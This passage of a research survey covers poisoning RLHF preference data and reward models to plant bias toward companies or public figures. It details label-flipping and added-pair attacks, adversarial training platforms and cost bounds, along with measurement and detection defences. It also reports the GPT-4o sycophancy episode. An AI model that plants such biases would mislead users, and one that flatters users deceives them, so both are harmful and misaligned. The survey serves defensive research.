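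According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believed that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not measure how much the ratings contributed. It also did not explain how it turned the ratings into a reward, so the episode doesn't show that a reward model trained on them was at fault.

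The episode shows that user ratings can feed into the reward for a widely used model, and that a change in behaviour can pass the developer's checks. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. A developer that doesn't measure sentiment toward particular companies could miss a planted bias in the same way.

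An attacker would have a harder task than the users who caused this shift by accident. Many of those users probably shared a mild preference for agreement, while an attacker's ratings would compete with those of a very large population. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one user in a thousand rated one reply a week, 100 false ratings would be 0.02% of the weekly total. The smallest share of false ratings tested in *LLM Hypnosis* was about 1%.

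However, a planted bias might last longer than the sycophancy did. The sycophancy appeared in all kinds of conversation, and OpenAI recognised it within two days of the full release. Favourable treatment of one company would appear mainly when users asked about that company or its market, and most of them would have no neutral answer to compare it with.

OpenAI's two statements and the attack studies discussed so far report no confirmed case of someone using a reward model to plant sentiment toward an entity in a deployed system. All the deliberate attacks took place in researchers' own training runs. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because outsiders rarely see a company's preference data or reward models and could hardly trace a slanted answer back to them.

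### Annotators who flip labels

An annotator who compares two ready-made replies can lie only about which is better. *RLHFPoison* tested such an attack, called RankPoison, by flipping 5% of the labels in a harmlessness dataset. Its main result, mentioned earlier in the discussion of the two thresholds, was longer replies after PPO. A second experiment tied the preference for length to a trigger, a common word at the start of a question. The table compares RankPoison with a clean run and with a simpler attack that flipped labels at random among the suitable pairs.

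| Measure | Clean | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer reply higher, with trigger | 32.9% | 58.6% | 64.8% |
| The same, without trigger | 43.6% | 44.0% | 44.3% |
| Average reply length in tokens, with trigger | 65.3 | 67.1 | 80.8 |
| The same, without trigger | 62.3 | 61.3 | 71.1 |
| Policy's reply is longer than the clean policy's, with trigger | – | 45.9% | 70.15% |
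| The same, without trigger | – | 37.6% | 54.37% |

The poisoned reward model's bias towards longer replies was almost entirely limited to prompts with the trigger. On other prompts, it favoured longer replies hardly more often than the clean model did. Yet the policy's replies to prompts without the trigger still grew by about 14%, compared with 24% for prompts with it, so PPO apparently spread some of the bias to other prompts. A developer who tested this reward model only on prompts without the trigger would have found almost nothing, even though training with it also changed the policy's replies to those prompts.

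Random flips changed the reward model's triggered preference almost as much as RankPoison did, but they hardly changed the length of the policy's replies. Rando and Tramèr also found that a policy is harder to corrupt than a reward model. An annotator who simply flips every convenient label may therefore have little effect on the policy.

The more effective attack required access to the whole dataset to choose which labels to flip, which *RLHFPoison* lists as a limitation. A single annotator sees only their own share. The dataset has about 330,000 pairs, so 5% is roughly 16,500 labels. At one comparison a minute, an annotator would need 275 hours to flip that many, and longer if most of the pairs they saw were unsuitable. A group of annotators or a dishonest contractor could reach that number more easily.

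A further test targeted exclamation marks, which are closer to tone than reply length is. After labels were flipped to favour them, again at a rate of 5%, they appeared in 76.3% of the policy's replies, compared with 1.7% for a clean model. Poisoning only the reward model can therefore make a rare trait common, which is some evidence against Baumgärtner and colleagues' expectation that such attacks need a behaviour the policy already shows fairly often. Praise for a drug company may be harder to induce, though, because it fits few answers, while a policy can add an exclamation mark to any sentence.

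### Training platforms

A company without its own specialists may send its preference data to a training service or run open-source software that someone else maintains. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes a platform that looks for preference pairs on a chosen topic and flips some of their labels before training the reward model. Customers whose data don't cover the topic get normal results, which makes the platform look trustworthy.

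In the experiment, a customer wanted to reduce hate speech and the platform worked against that goal. The training set had 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, a quarter of them with hateful content. When the platform flipped all the labels in that quarter, accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 65.7% to 59.1% for one small reward model and from 66.7% to 63.4% for another. When it flipped a quarter of the targeted labels, or about 6% of the whole dataset, accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points. A customer might not notice this drop, especially if the platform also reported the score.

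Entezami and Naseh then trained three versions of GPT-2 with PPO and scored their replies with a clean reward model. The policies trained on corrupted rewards generally scored lower, though the pattern varied between models. The largest model had 762 million parameters, far fewer than current systems have. They did not directly measure how often the policies wrote hate speech, and they mention bias against commercial brands only as a possible harm.

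The experiment gives modest support to a broader concern about dishonest training platforms. Flipping labels is one of the mildest attacks open to such a platform, which also controls the reward model and the policy and could alter either directly. Checking the original dataset would not reveal the attack, because the customer's own copy stays clean, so the customer would have to test the returned models.

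### The cost of adding pairs and of flipping labels

An attacker who adds pairs can write any number of replies on any subject, while one who flips labels is limited to existing comparisons. Theorists have tried to calculate how much tampering each kind of attack requires, using simplified models of training.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how many added pairs would make the trained policy match one that the attacker has chosen. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features of a reply. For single replies trained with a KL penalty, one of their results guarantees that the attacker needs no more than

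( 2n · ‖ω‖ + λ · ‖ω‖² ) / 0.278

added pairs, rounded up. Here n is the number of existing pairs, ω is the set of reward weights that would produce the attacker's policy, ‖ω‖ is the overall size of those weights, and λ is a penalty on large weights during reward-model training.

The attacker may need to add many pairs because the existing pairs may move the reward model away from the attacker's target, and each added pair can offset only a limited amount of that movement. A pair has little effect if its two replies are nearly alike, or if they differ so much that the model soon ranks them correctly and stops learning from them. Between these extremes, one pair can contribute at most 0.278.

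If ‖ω‖ is 1, the scores of two replies can differ by at most 2 in this model. If λ is also negligible, the formula gives about 7.2 added pairs for every existing one. That would be about 316,000 added pairs for the 44,000 HH-RLHF pairs in *Best-of-Venom*, but *Best-of-Venom* added only 2,000.

The two results are compatible because the formula gives a number of added pairs that is always enough, even if every existing pair counts against the attacker's target as strongly as possible and the attacker wants to control the policy's behaviour on every prompt. Ordinary preference data contain little that counts against a narrow opinion about Coca-Cola, and Nika and colleagues note that the attacker needs no added pairs if the existing data already lead to the target.

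Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, summarise this work as showing that an attacker must add pairs in proportion to the size of the original dataset. The proofs do not establish this. The number of added pairs proved sufficient grows with the dataset, but the only lower bound on the number needed, which applies to DPO, becomes weaker as the dataset grows.

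That weakness also affects Nika and colleagues' comparison of DPO and RLHF, which concludes that DPO's resistance to poisoning improves relative to RLHF's as the attacker's policy gets further from the starting one. Sanderson and colleagues found DPO easier to poison in practice. The theoretical comparison relies on the same DPO result and gives no useful guarantee when the existing dataset is large, so it can't outweigh the experiment.

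Their other assumptions favour the attacker: the attacker knows everything about the training and can write a pair of replies with any desired difference in features, and the developer's training reaches the exact optimum. They leave label flipping to later work.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies an annotator who can change only labels. If the features are fixed, the labels affect the reward model only through one total per feature. With 300,000 pairs and 4,000 features, for example, many different sets of flipped labels would produce the same reward model, some much smaller than others. The number of labels flipped in a known attack may therefore overstate the number needed. The proofs assume that the attacker sees the labelled dataset and can adjust the probability of each label smoothly, whereas a real annotator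 gives one answer or the other.

Yang and colleagues derived a minimum for a simplified form of DPO:

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

The quantity g describes how strongly the clean data would push a policy away from the attacker's target if the policy had already reached it, and β is the weight on the KL penalty. One flip can change that push by at most 2β, so the attacker needs many flips when the push is strong. There may also be no set of flips that works, because the attacker can't create the comparisons that the target requires.

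This last limit may matter most for sentiment toward a company. Hardly any chosen replies in HH-RLHF name Starbucks, so an annotator would have few relevant labels to flip. An annotator who also writes the prompts, as Rando and Tramèr assumed, could create the missing comparisons by asking about Starbucks.

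## Measuring a model's sentiment toward an entity

The attack studies above measured success in different ways. PoisonBench counted how often a model mentioned Starbucks, *Best-of-Venom* counted replies that mentioned a target in the intended tone, and *LLM Hypnosis* made a model choose between two statements. Poisoning can change a model's score on one of these measures and barely affect its score on another. Researchers mostly use four measures.

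- The mention rate is the share of all replies that name the target entity.
- Conditional sentiment is the share of positive or negative replies among those that discuss the entity.
- A direct preference question asks the model for an opinion, such as which of two airlines is better.
- A likelihood comparison takes two sentences that are identical except for the entity's name and checks which one the model considers more probable.

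### Mention rate and conditional sentiment

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about food and drink, then counts the replies that name either of two companies.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive replies | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral replies | 48 | 1 |
| Hostile replies | 6 | 4 |
| Mention rate | 60% | 5% |
| Hostile share of replies that name the company | 10% | 80% |
| Hostile share of all replies | 6% | 4% |

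A tester who looked only at the mention rate would suspect that someone had promoted Company A, although the model is mostly neutral about it. The tester would overlook Company B, even though a customer who asked about it would probably get a hostile answer.

The last row multiplies the mention rate by the hostile share, which is how *Best-of-Venom* reports its results. This product is a fair measure of how much hostile text users will see, but here it makes Company A look worse treated than Company B. Two of the HH-RLHF runs that planted criticism had a similar problem. In both, about three quarters of the final top-ranked replies that named the target were critical, but nearly every reply named the target in the Planned Parenthood run, and only 0.8% did in the Pfizer run.

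Conditional sentiment is also unreliable when mentions are rare. If 4 out of 5 replies are hostile, a standard 95% confidence interval for the hostile share runs from about 38% to 96%. The tester can get more data by asking about Company B directly, but nearly every reply will then name it, so the mention rate won't show how often the model brings up the company on its own. Measuring both therefore takes two sets of questions, one on ordinary subjects and one about the company.

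Neither measure detects bias by omission. A reply that leaves out a product recall can be neutral in tone and still favour the manufacturer.

### Direct questions

Asking a model directly about an entity works even if the model seldom mentions it, and the answer is easy to score. But a model may decline to name a favourite airline and still recommend the same one whenever a user plans a trip. Direct questions can also show a larger change than free answers do. In *LLM Hypnosis*, false ratings about financial news changed the model's choice between two statements much more readily than its free answers.

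The question's format can also affect the answer. *Layer of Truth* (2025), which studied false facts planted during pretraining, describes a model that answered "puck" in every question format before the poisoning, but "ball" in the direct-question and true/false formats afterwards. A tester should therefore ask in several formats, and also reverse the order of the two names in case the model tends to pick whichever comes first.

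### Swapping the names in a sentence

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the sentence. A tester who can read these probabilities can supply a sentence claiming that Boeing builds more reliable aircraft than Airbus, swap the two names, and see which version is more probable, without waiting for the model to write about either company.

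*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) used an early form of this test on 50 pairs of competing products and companies. GPT-4o wrote two replies to each prompt, one favouring each competitor. The attack counted as a success if the poisoned model gave the higher probability to the reply favouring the planted choice. The two replies could differ in wording as well as in the competitor they favoured.

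Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, removed this difference by changing only the names. They studied pretraining, which comes before the preference training discussed so far, and used no reward model. They trained small language models on web text containing planted comparisons between Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, or Pfizer and Moderna. They tested each model on 20 new comparisons for its pair. The table shows how often the models favoured the company promoted in the planted text when that text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, averaged over the three pairs.

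| Model size (parameters) | Clean, after pretraining | Poisoned, after pretraining | Clean, after fine-tuning | Poisoned, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

The clean models scored slightly above 50%, so they already leaned toward the companies that the attack was meant to promote. For the largest model, the poison added about 19 percentage points after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples reduced this to less than 3 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero with only 60 test comparisons in total.

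Swapping names works best when both names appear in both sentences, as they usually did in this study. If each sentence contains only one name, the more common name tends to make its sentence more probable whatever the sentence claims. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing praise with criticism:

[ log P(A is reliable) − log P(B is reliable) ] − [ log P(A is unreliable) − log P(B is unreliable) ]

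The advantage of a familiar name appears in both brackets, so it largely cancels. A positive result then means that the model associates reliability with A more than with B.

A likelihood comparison can still exaggerate the bias users will see, because the more probable of two sentences may be one the model would almost never write. After training, for example, the likelihoods of the models in the October 2026 experiment favored negative views of AI much more strongly than the text they wrote did. The test also requires access to the model's probabilities, which a company selling the model as a service may not provide.

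### How automatic judges distort the result

Measuring conditional sentiment requires judging whether each reply is favourable, and researchers usually use another language model for this. In *Best-of-Venom*, PaLM 2 labelled replies as positive, neutral or negative about the target. Baumgärtner and colleagues labelled 480 of the policies' replies by hand and found that PaLM 2 had labelled 90.2% of them correctly. Its accuracy was 95.8% in the SHP runs that planted praise, but only 80.0% in the HH-RLHF runs that planted criticism. They don't report whether it more often missed criticism or mislabelled other replies as negative.

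An accuracy of 90% can be far too low for detecting something rare. Suppose 1,000 replies all discuss a company, 20 of them are hostile, and a judge classifies hostile and other replies correctly 90.2% of the time. It will correctly flag about 18 of the hostile replies and wrongly flag about 96 of the other 980. The judge therefore reports about 114 hostile replies, or 11%, when the true figure is 2%, and only about one in six of the replies it flags is hostile.

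Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation, which for hostile replies is

reported rate = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀)

where θ is the true rate, q₁ is the share of hostile replies that the judge labels hostile, and q₀ is the share of other replies that it labels correctly. A judge with equal error rates overstates anything that occurs in less than half of the replies and understates anything more common. If the two error rates are known, the tester can solve for the true rate:

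θ = (reported rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the figures above, the correction recovers the 2%, but it depends heavily on q₀. If the judge classified 92% of the non-hostile replies correctly instead of 90.2%, it would label 9.6% of all replies hostile, and a tester who still used 90.2% in the correction would get a result slightly below zero.

Lee and colleagues therefore estimate q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the judge have labelled. This set must be large when hostility is rare. Even if people had checked 480 non-hostile replies, uncertainty about q₀ alone would leave a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, more than the 2% the tester wants to measure. It may be easier to have people read all 114 flagged replies, to remove the false alarms, and a random sample of the rest, to estimate how many hostile replies the judge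 missed.

Searching for the company's name first also limits the effect of the judge's errors. *Best-of-Venom* counted only replies that contained the target's name. Pfizer was mentioned in 0.8% of replies, so the judge's errors could not have raised the share counted as hostile above 0.8%.

### Uneven sentiment in models that nobody set out to poison

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) measured how 16 open-weight models treat politicians, countries and companies. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each of 12 classification tasks, such as judging financial risk or the credibility of a government's actions. Each sentence had a gap for a name and enough evidence to determine the correct label whatever the name was. In one, a country published an ambitious plan, but its funding claims collapsed when partners asked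 for proof, so the correct label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria.

The models classified the sentences with each name inserted, in three languages and with four versions of the instructions, which produced 1.9 billion data points. For each sentence, a name's score is how many standard deviations the model's rating lies above or below its average for all names of that kind. Averaged over all tasks and settings, Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Coca-Cola and Donald Trump, both targets in the attack studies, scored +0.64 and −0.87.

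The scores are relative, so a zero means that a model's sentiment toward an entity is average, not necessarily neutral. The averages also hide differences between tasks. Israel averaged about +0.15 in three tasks but −0.43 when the sentences were about breaches of international law. A planted bias that affected only one kind of question could disappear in the average.

Elbouanani and colleagues compared the scores from their synthetic sentences with scores from real sentences in news, social media, financial reports and fact-checks. For Llama-3-70B before instruction tuning, the correlation ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on GPT-5.1's style, though GPT-5.1 had also rewritten some of the real sentences to remove revealing details. A more serious limit is that the audit tested only classification, so it shows how models interpret text about an entity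 but not what they write about it.

In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) tested models' written advice with 2,070 questions on ten subjects, including electric cars, hotels and universities. GPT-4o wrote the questions to suit nine kinds of customer, such as people on a budget or interested in health. In March 2025 the team put the questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and recorded up to five recommendations from each reply.

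Each model had a favourite in each subject and, on average, included it among its recommendations in 70% to 76% of replies. All three models recommended Tesla in about 90% of replies about electric cars. The preferences persisted across the kinds of customer, and when the team repeated the questions about laptops, the brands ranked in almost the same order each time.

These figures are mention rates for questions that invite a recommendation, so they don't measure how warmly a model describes a brand. With five places available, a well-known brand can appear in nearly every reply without ever coming first. GPT-4o also gave direct recommendations 97.5% of the time and Gemini only 73%, so a lower mention rate for a brand may only mean that the model makes fewer recommendations overall.

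Rienecker and colleagues compared some of the results with market data to see whether the most recommended options were simply the market leaders. The ten largest running-shoe brands by sales include four American, three European and three Asian companies, but the models recommended mostly American ones. Other comparisons are weaker. For weekend trips, for example, the team compared the recommended cities with the cities that have the most international visitors, but someone planning a weekend away may want a place nearby. All three models have since been superseded, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

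### Why uneven sentiment isn't evidence of poisoning

Neither audit looked for an attack, and ordinary causes could explain what they found. If a company sold dangerous products, some negative replies about it are warranted, and a model that treated it like its competitors would be less accurate. The amount and tone of the training text about an entity could also affect the model's sentiment. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that the low score of TEPCO, the Japanese electricity company, may reflect coverage of the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Rienecker and colleagues attribute the preference for American brands mainly to the large share of American, English-language material in training data, but they did not test this.

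Ordinary alignment can also change sentiment, through the raters' views, the guidelines they follow and the design of the reward model. Elbouanani and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had smaller biases than models without instruction tuning, but in the same direction. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the paper gives the same pair of averages, 0.432 and 0.346, for two different quantities. They could not separate the effects of the steps of post-training.

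An invented name may not be a fully neutral standard for comparison. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found it difficult to make fictional names completely neutral, partly because models associated non-Western names with negative sentiment.

The best comparison for a suspect model is a matched clean model, trained the same way from the same pretrained model but without the suspect data. Facts about the entity, pretraining text and the developer's usual alignment then affect both models equally. If Coca-Cola scores +0.64 in both, the suspect data did not cause the preference. If it scores much higher in the suspect model, the data probably caused the difference, especially if scores vary little across several clean training runs.

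Comparing the suspect model with a matched model also removes some of the judge's error. In the earlier illustration, a clean model with 2% hostile replies would appear to have about 11%, and a suspect model with 12% would appear to have about 19%. Both measured rates are too high, but their difference of 8 points is close to the true difference of 10 because most of the false alarms cancel out.

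The judge's errors cancel only if it makes the same kinds of mistake on both models. Suppose both models are hostile in 2% of replies, but the suspect model writes in a drier style and the judge is right about only 85% of its non-hostile replies. The judge would then report about 16% for the suspect model and 11% for the clean one, although they are equally hostile.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that judges' errors can differ this much in practice. Fiedler had a language model mark two other models' answers to biology questions. The judge's quality, measured as q₀ + q₁ − 1 (1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses), was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In the case study, applying a single correction to both models could put the less accurate one ahead, with apparent confidence. People should therefore estimate the judge's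 errors separately for the suspect model and the clean one, by checking a sample of replies from each.

Only someone with the training data and enough computing power can build a matched clean model. Outsiders usually have to compare a model with its predecessor or a rival, and these differ for many reasons unrelated to poisoning. Elbouanani and colleagues found slightly larger biases in Qwen3 models than in Qwen2.5 models of the same size, but financial companies scored significantly lower in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than in its predecessor. An outsider who saw only the change for one bank could easily mistake it for an attack.

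## Filtering the preference data

A developer may prefer to find and delete the poisoned pairs before training, because comparing a suspect model with a matched clean one takes a second training run and can reveal a bias only after training has produced it. Baumgärtner and colleagues expect such filtering to be ineffective against their attack because the planted replies look so much like ordinary ones.

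### How well the planted replies were hidden

Baumgärtner and colleagues compared each planted reply with the good reply that PaLM 2 had reworked to make it. They measured similarity in two ways. The first compares lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each reply. The second, called Rouge-L, is based on the longest series of words that two replies share in the same order. Similarity was high on both measures, and the researchers conclude that anomaly detection or clustering could not easily remove the planted replies. By contrast, they expect a developer to notice the artificial trigger words and wrong labels used in the *BadGPT* attack.

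However, they report no test of a detector, and another measure in the same appendix points the other way. It compares how often each token occurs in two groups of replies, using a symmetric form of the KL divergence that is zero when the frequencies are identical. On HH-RLHF, the originally preferred replies differed from the rejected ones by 0.151 and from the planted ones by 0.271. On SHP, the figures were 0.108 and 0.319. The preferred replies therefore differed more in word frequency from the planted replies than from the rejected ones. A developer couldn't calculate these figures without knowing which replies were planted, but they show a difference in word frequencies that a detector could look for.

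Making the poisoned data harder to detect might also make it less effective. Runs in which the planted replies differed more from the originals tended to produce more of the mentions the attacker wanted after fine-tuning and after the first best-of-N round, though the correlation faded in later rounds.

The close resemblance could even help a developer find the poisoned pairs, because they reused prompts from the dataset and the original pairs stayed in it. Each of the 43,835 pairs in the HH-RLHF subset has a different prompt. A prompt that appeared a second time, with almost the same chosen reply plus a remark about an oil company, would stand out in a routine search for duplicates. SHP has about nine pairs for each question, so repeated prompts are normal there, but near-copies of a single reply should be rarer. This check works only if the originals are in the same dataset.

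### Counting names

Each planted reply may look ordinary, but together they repeat one name. The table shows how many replies would name the target in each poisoned dataset, calculated from the experiment's published design. The counts exclude any mentions already in the data before poisoning.

| | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs after poisoning | 45,835 | 352,218 |
| Chosen replies that name the target | 1,500 (3.3%) | 2,750 (0.8%) |
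| Rejected replies that name the target | 1,000 (2.2%) | 1,500 (0.4%) |

At the rates Fu and colleagues found in the larger version of HH-RLHF, a clean set of 43,835 pairs would contain about 10 chosen replies that name Starbucks and 76 that name Trump. The poisoned set would contain 1,500 that name the target, about 140 times the Starbucks count and 20 times the Trump count. The version of the attack with half as many poisoned pairs would still contain 750.

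A developer could look for such a surge by listing every company, person and group named in the chosen replies, comparing each one's share with its share in a reference dataset, and inspecting the names whose share rose most. The developer doesn't need to suspect any particular target. Baumgärtner and colleagues do not report trying this.

The comparison works best if the reference dataset covers similar subjects, dates from a similar time and comes from a source that the attacker could not reach. An older copy of the same dataset would work well if it predates the poisoning. If the reference covers different subjects, hundreds of harmless names will appear to have surged, and the planted one may be hard to spot among them. The software also has to recognise variants of a name, such as Coke for Coca-Cola.

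Even a good reference would produce false alarms. A new product, an election or a scandal can make a name common within months. Data from a company's support service will mention that company constantly, and a batch of questions from a forum about one video game will mention its publisher. A language model that writes replies for a dataset may also overuse certain examples, as the models in the earlier audit did when they repeatedly recommended Tesla.

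The prompts would help separate most of these cases from the poison in *Best-of-Venom*. When a company's name appears often for a legitimate reason, users are usually asking about the company or its market. The planted remarks mostly appeared in answers about something else. A developer could therefore count a reply only if it names an entity and the prompt mentions neither that entity nor its line of business.

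A developer who checks only whether the name appears mainly in chosen replies could miss the poisoning. The HH-RLHF attack included pairs in which the rejected reply named the target in the opposite tone, so 1,000 pairs would name it only in the chosen reply and 500 only in the rejected one. Unpoisoned data could easily show the same two-to-one ratio for a popular product. The pattern becomes clear only when the developer also measures tone, because planted mentions in the wanted tone are always in chosen replies and those in the opposite tone are always in rejected ones.

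Counting how often each entity is named would miss some attacks. An annotator who flips labels adds no mentions to the dataset, though the flips may move some from the rejected replies to the chosen ones. The check is weakest when poisoned pairs answer questions about the target, because both replies naturally name it and differ only in tone. It works best against replies that promote the target unprompted.

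A false alarm need not remove much good data, however. A developer who deleted every pair naming Starbucks from a clean set of this size would lose only about ten chosen replies. Deleting every pair that contains a common name would remove more, including the honest comparisons that teach a reward model to accept fair criticism, so the developer should have people read those pairs first.

### Tracing a bias to single training pairs

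Another approach starts from the damage and works back to the data. An influence function estimates how a model's error on some test examples would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Researchers can use it to rank preference pairs by the harm they do without retraining the reward model once for every pair. The estimate for training pair i is

influence(i) = − g_val · H⁻¹ · g_i

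The terms have these meanings:

- g_i is the gradient of the loss on pair i, a list with one number for each adjustable parameter of the reward model. Each number gives the rate at which the loss on this pair rises as that parameter increases.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average loss over all the training pairs. It describes how strongly the rest of the data resists a change in the parameters.
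- g_val is the gradient of the loss on a separate set of validation pairs, whose labels the developer trusts.

The calculation runs from right to left. Training on pair i pushes the parameters against the gradient of that pair's loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, gives the resulting change in the parameters, and multiplying that by g_val gives the change in validation loss. If the result is positive, the pair is suspect, because giving it more weight would make the reward model worse on the validation set.

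A reward model with a single parameter shows how influence scores could expose a planted preference. Let w be the amount that the model adds to the score of any reply naming a certain company, and suppose that poisoning has raised w to 1. Assume that the replies in each pair would otherwise score the same. In a poisoned training pair, the chosen reply names the company and the rejected one doesn't, so the loss is −log σ(w) and its gradient is −0.27. In the validation pair, the better reply leaves the name out, so the loss is −log σ(−w) and its gradient is 0.73. The influence is −0.73 × (1/H) × (−0.27), or about 0.2/H, where H is the second derivative of the training loss. H is positive here, so the influence is positive too, which marks the training pair as harmful.

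Now suppose that neither reply in the validation pair names the company. Changing w has no effect on the loss for that pair, so g_val and the influence of every poisoned pair are both zero. In a real reward model, millions of parameters each affect many subjects, so the influence wouldn't be exactly zero. But the developer would have to distinguish a small effect from all the other reasons a pair might raise or lower the loss.

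### Tests on length and flattery

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the method on two common biases of human raters. They took 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped either 6.56% of the labels to favour longer replies or 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B and tried to find the flipped pairs. The validation set for length had 2,629 pairs whose chosen reply was helpful and short, and the one for sycophancy had 171 pairs whose chosen reply was helpful without flattering the user.

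Influence functions had an AUROC (the measure used earlier for the detector of tampering policies) of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Other detectors that score each pair reached about 0.6. Two of these measured how far a training pair's internal representation lay from those of the validation pairs, and two used the reward model's uncertainty about the label. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the better reply in each pair. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions found more of the flipped pairs than either model, by margins of 5.3% to 25.6%.

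They also applied the length test to HH-RLHF without flipping any labels. People who reread the 100 most suspect pairs judged 47 to be mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 to be mislabelled. The ranking clearly helps find bad labels, but deleting the top 100 pairs without checking them would also have removed 38 that were correctly labelled.

The size of the calculation used to be the main practical obstacle. Min and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, but each gradient still had 42 million numbers, and storing one for each of 100,000 pairs would take about 16 terabytes. They compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes and used an approximation that avoids computing the full Hessian. Preparing 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. They warn that the approximation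 may become less accurate for larger models.

### What a developer gains without a suspect

The validation set largely determines what the method finds. Min and colleagues got worse results from a general validation set than from one built to expose the bias. A validation set from another dataset also did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.620. But as few as 50 well-chosen pairs were enough for accurate detection.

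This is encouraging for a developer who suspects that someone has poisoned the data to promote Coca-Cola. The developer could write 50 pairs in which a good reply is preferred to the same reply with an irrelevant remark about Coca-Cola. Those pairs might expose the poison, though Min and colleagues did not test planted names. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular entity wouldn't know which pairs to write.

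Ordinary validation pairs would probably be little help in finding the planted pairs. The poisoned reward models in *Best-of-Venom* ranked ordinary pairs as accurately as the clean models did, so the planted pairs together did almost no harm to ordinary performance. Accuracy isn't quite the same as the loss that influence functions use, but a method that looks for pairs that damage ordinary performance is unlikely to pick out pairs that don't.

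Even for ordinary errors, cleaning the data can bring only modest gains. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of summaries. Using 100 random validation pairs, they removed the 10% of training pairs that appeared most harmful and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, the largest gain for any amount they removed. They call the approach promising but acknowledge that the gain over training on all the data was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, a single accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true gain could well be zero.

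A developer could instead test many possible targets in turn. Most of the computing time goes into preparing the training pairs, and that work can be reused. Scoring 1,000 companies, people and groups at 92 seconds each would take about 26 hours, plus the time to process their validation pairs. The developer would still have to write 50,000 validation pairs, presumably with a language model, and investigate the false alarms from 1,000 tests. Counting names first would shorten the list of targets to test.

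### Reading features inside the reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for questionable pairs by examining what a reward model responds to. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features, here at most 64 out of 16,384. Each feature is meant to stand for something people can recognise, such as insults or the protection of personal data.

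They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs and noted which features were more active in chosen replies than in rejected ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o rated how closely the most one-sided features related to safety, and 32 were kept. They then used those features to score how much safer the chosen reply in each pair looked than the rejected one. A low score suggests a wrong or unhelpful label.

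Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs and retraining gave these results on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models:

| Reward model | All pairs | Random 4% removed | Lowest-scoring 4% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 92.30 | 92.97 | 94.20 |
| 3 billion parameters | 94.86 | 94.32 | 96.46 |

Scores for ordinary conversation also rose slightly. The safety gains are small but probably not just chance. When Shi and colleagues removed 2% to 10% of the pairs at random, the smaller model's safety score never exceeded 92.97.

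The experiment concerned safety, not sentiment toward entities. Shi and colleagues say the method extends readily to other subjects, but a company is a harder case. The researchers knew what kind of feature they wanted and could ask GPT-4o to pick it out, while a developer who doesn't suspect a particular entity would have to consider one-sided features on every subject. An autoencoder with 16,384 features also can't have a separate one for every company and public figure, so a single feature might respond to soft drinks in general, or to advertising. An advertising feature could be more useful to a developer than one for Coca-Cola, since it might expose promotion of a brand that nobody suspected.

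The method's first step ranks features before anyone selects a subject, so it might serve as such a search. The pairs with the opposite tone would again blur the result. A feature that responded equally to every mention of the target would be active in 1,500 chosen and 1,000 rejected replies on HH-RLHF. On the measure of one-sidedness in *SAFER*, which runs from −1 to 1, it would score at most 0.2, compared with 0.59 for the top-ranked safety feature. A feature for praise of the target would stand out more, if the autoencoder had learned one.

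### Where the data came from

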